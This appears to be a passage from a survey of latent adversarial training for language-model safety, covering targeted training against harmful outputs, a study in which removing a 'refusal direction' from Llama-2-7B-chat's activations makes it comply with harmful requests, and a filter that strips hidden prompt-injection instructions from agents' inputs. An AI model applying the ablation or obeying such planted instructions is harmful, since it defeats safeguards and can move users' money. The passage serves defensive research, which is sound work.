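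The change of threat also alters what counts as evidence. Croce and Hein could check LAT's gain on CIFAR-10 because the pixel budget was fixed. The safety experiments had no standard attack comparable to AutoAttack. Kaufmann and colleagues' attacks offer a fixed test for images, but the trojan tests use triggers that the researchers planted themselves, at a strength they chose. Such a test is also harder to standardise in principle, because once developers can train against a published list of failures, those failures are no longer unforeseen.

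### Targeted perturbations

In the experiments of 2024, the search raised the loss in any way it could. Casper and colleagues suggested that future work could instead look for perturbations that produce a specific bad output, and train the model to resist them. Sheshadri and colleagues took this step the same year with targeted latent adversarial training for language models. In the notation used for image classifiers, the search changes from maximising the loss on the correct answer y to minimising the loss on a harmful answer y_bad:

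min_δ L(g(h(x) + δ), y_bad), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If x is a request for help with a crime, y_bad might be a compliant answer, and the outer step trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation δ. The search no longer wastes steps on perturbations that only produce gibberish, which raise the loss but do not matter for safety. But the developer must be able to describe the bad behaviour in advance, so the targeted version only partly serves the original aim of dealing with unforeseen failures. The developer still doesn't need to know which prompt would cause the behaviour.

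### How refusal looks inside the trained model

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined what the untargeted method does to a model's refusals. Earlier work had found that chat models encode the decision to refuse largely along one direction in feature space. To find it, one subtracts the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. An attacker who controls the model can then remove this direction, r, from every activation vector:

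x′ = x − r (r · x), where r has length 1

Removing the direction r from a model can make it comply with harmful requests. Abbas and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with word-vector perturbations, and one trained with perturbations at the fourth layer, using Casper and colleagues' code. They computed r for each version from 100 pairs of requests, removed it, and tested the version on 520 harmful requests. The word-vector version still refused 38.08% of them, the original 20.38%, and the fourth-layer version 16.92%.

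Hidden-layer training gave no protection against this attack, and word-vector training gave some. Abbas and colleagues describe the hidden-layer model as notably worse than the original, but the difference is 18 requests and the two 95% confidence intervals overlap. Casper and colleagues did not have this kind of attack in mind, but training on changed activations might have been expected to help against it, since the attack also changes activations. It may have failed partly because training covered a limited change at one layer, while the attack removes a whole direction at every layer.

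The training also changed how the model represents refusal. Abbas and colleagues decomposed the differences between harmful and harmless requests into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the variation each explains. The top two directions explained about 74% in the hidden-layer model, 54% in the original and 49% in the word-vector model. Hidden-layer training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected the perturbations to spread it over more. The direction taken from the hidden-layer model was also the most effective for attacking all three versions. These results come from one model and one type of attack, and they concern a version trained to give good answers in general, without any harmful answer as a target.

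### A detector that trains on altered embeddings

The most direct evidence that feature-space training can work against real attacks on text comes from a small classifier. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) used this classifier as a filter for AI agents, which are language models that use tools and read outside material such as web pages and emails. An attacker can hide an instruction in that material, for example to send money to a certain account. The filter labels each sentence as malicious or harmless and deletes the malicious ones before the agent reads the text.

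A fixed pretrained encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers. It also encodes the user's request and the full text with and without the sentence. The difference between the two encodings of the text shows how much the sentence changes it. A small network learns to classify the combined list, x. During adversarial training, one FGSM step with a random start moves each malicious sentence's x in the direction that makes the network most likely to classify it as harmless.

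With the encoder frozen, the classifier cannot enlarge the features to make the perturbation insignificant, and the early layers cannot become more sensitive while the later ones learn to resist. Both problems affected the image methods. A perturbed x may still not correspond to any sentence. To measure how much this matters, Liu and colleagues trained a second version on real text, using malicious sentences that a language model had paraphrased.

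They tested both versions of the filter against AutoDojo, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the hidden instruction to get past a particular defended agent. Neither version had been trained on AutoDojo's attacks. The two gave nearly the same trade-off between security and the agent's success at its tasks, though the version trained on paraphrases usually preserved slightly more task success. AutoDojo is a better test than the fixed attacks in the earlier text experiments because it adapts to the defence, but it uses only the agent's behaviour, not the filter's gradients. Two of the filter's three developers also helped to build AutoDojo.

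Much of the protection came from the plain filter, before any adversarial training. On AgentDojo, a set of short agent tasks, the adaptive attack succeeded against a GPT-4o-mini agent 52.5% of the time with no defence and 8.0% with the plain filter. The filter also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 65.8% to 57.6%. Adversarial training could reduce the attack's success rate to zero on these tasks, with a modest further loss of usefulness. The right amount of adversarial training varied widely. On banking tasks it improved security with almost no loss of usefulness, while on GitHub tasks it made the agent much less useful for little gain in security.
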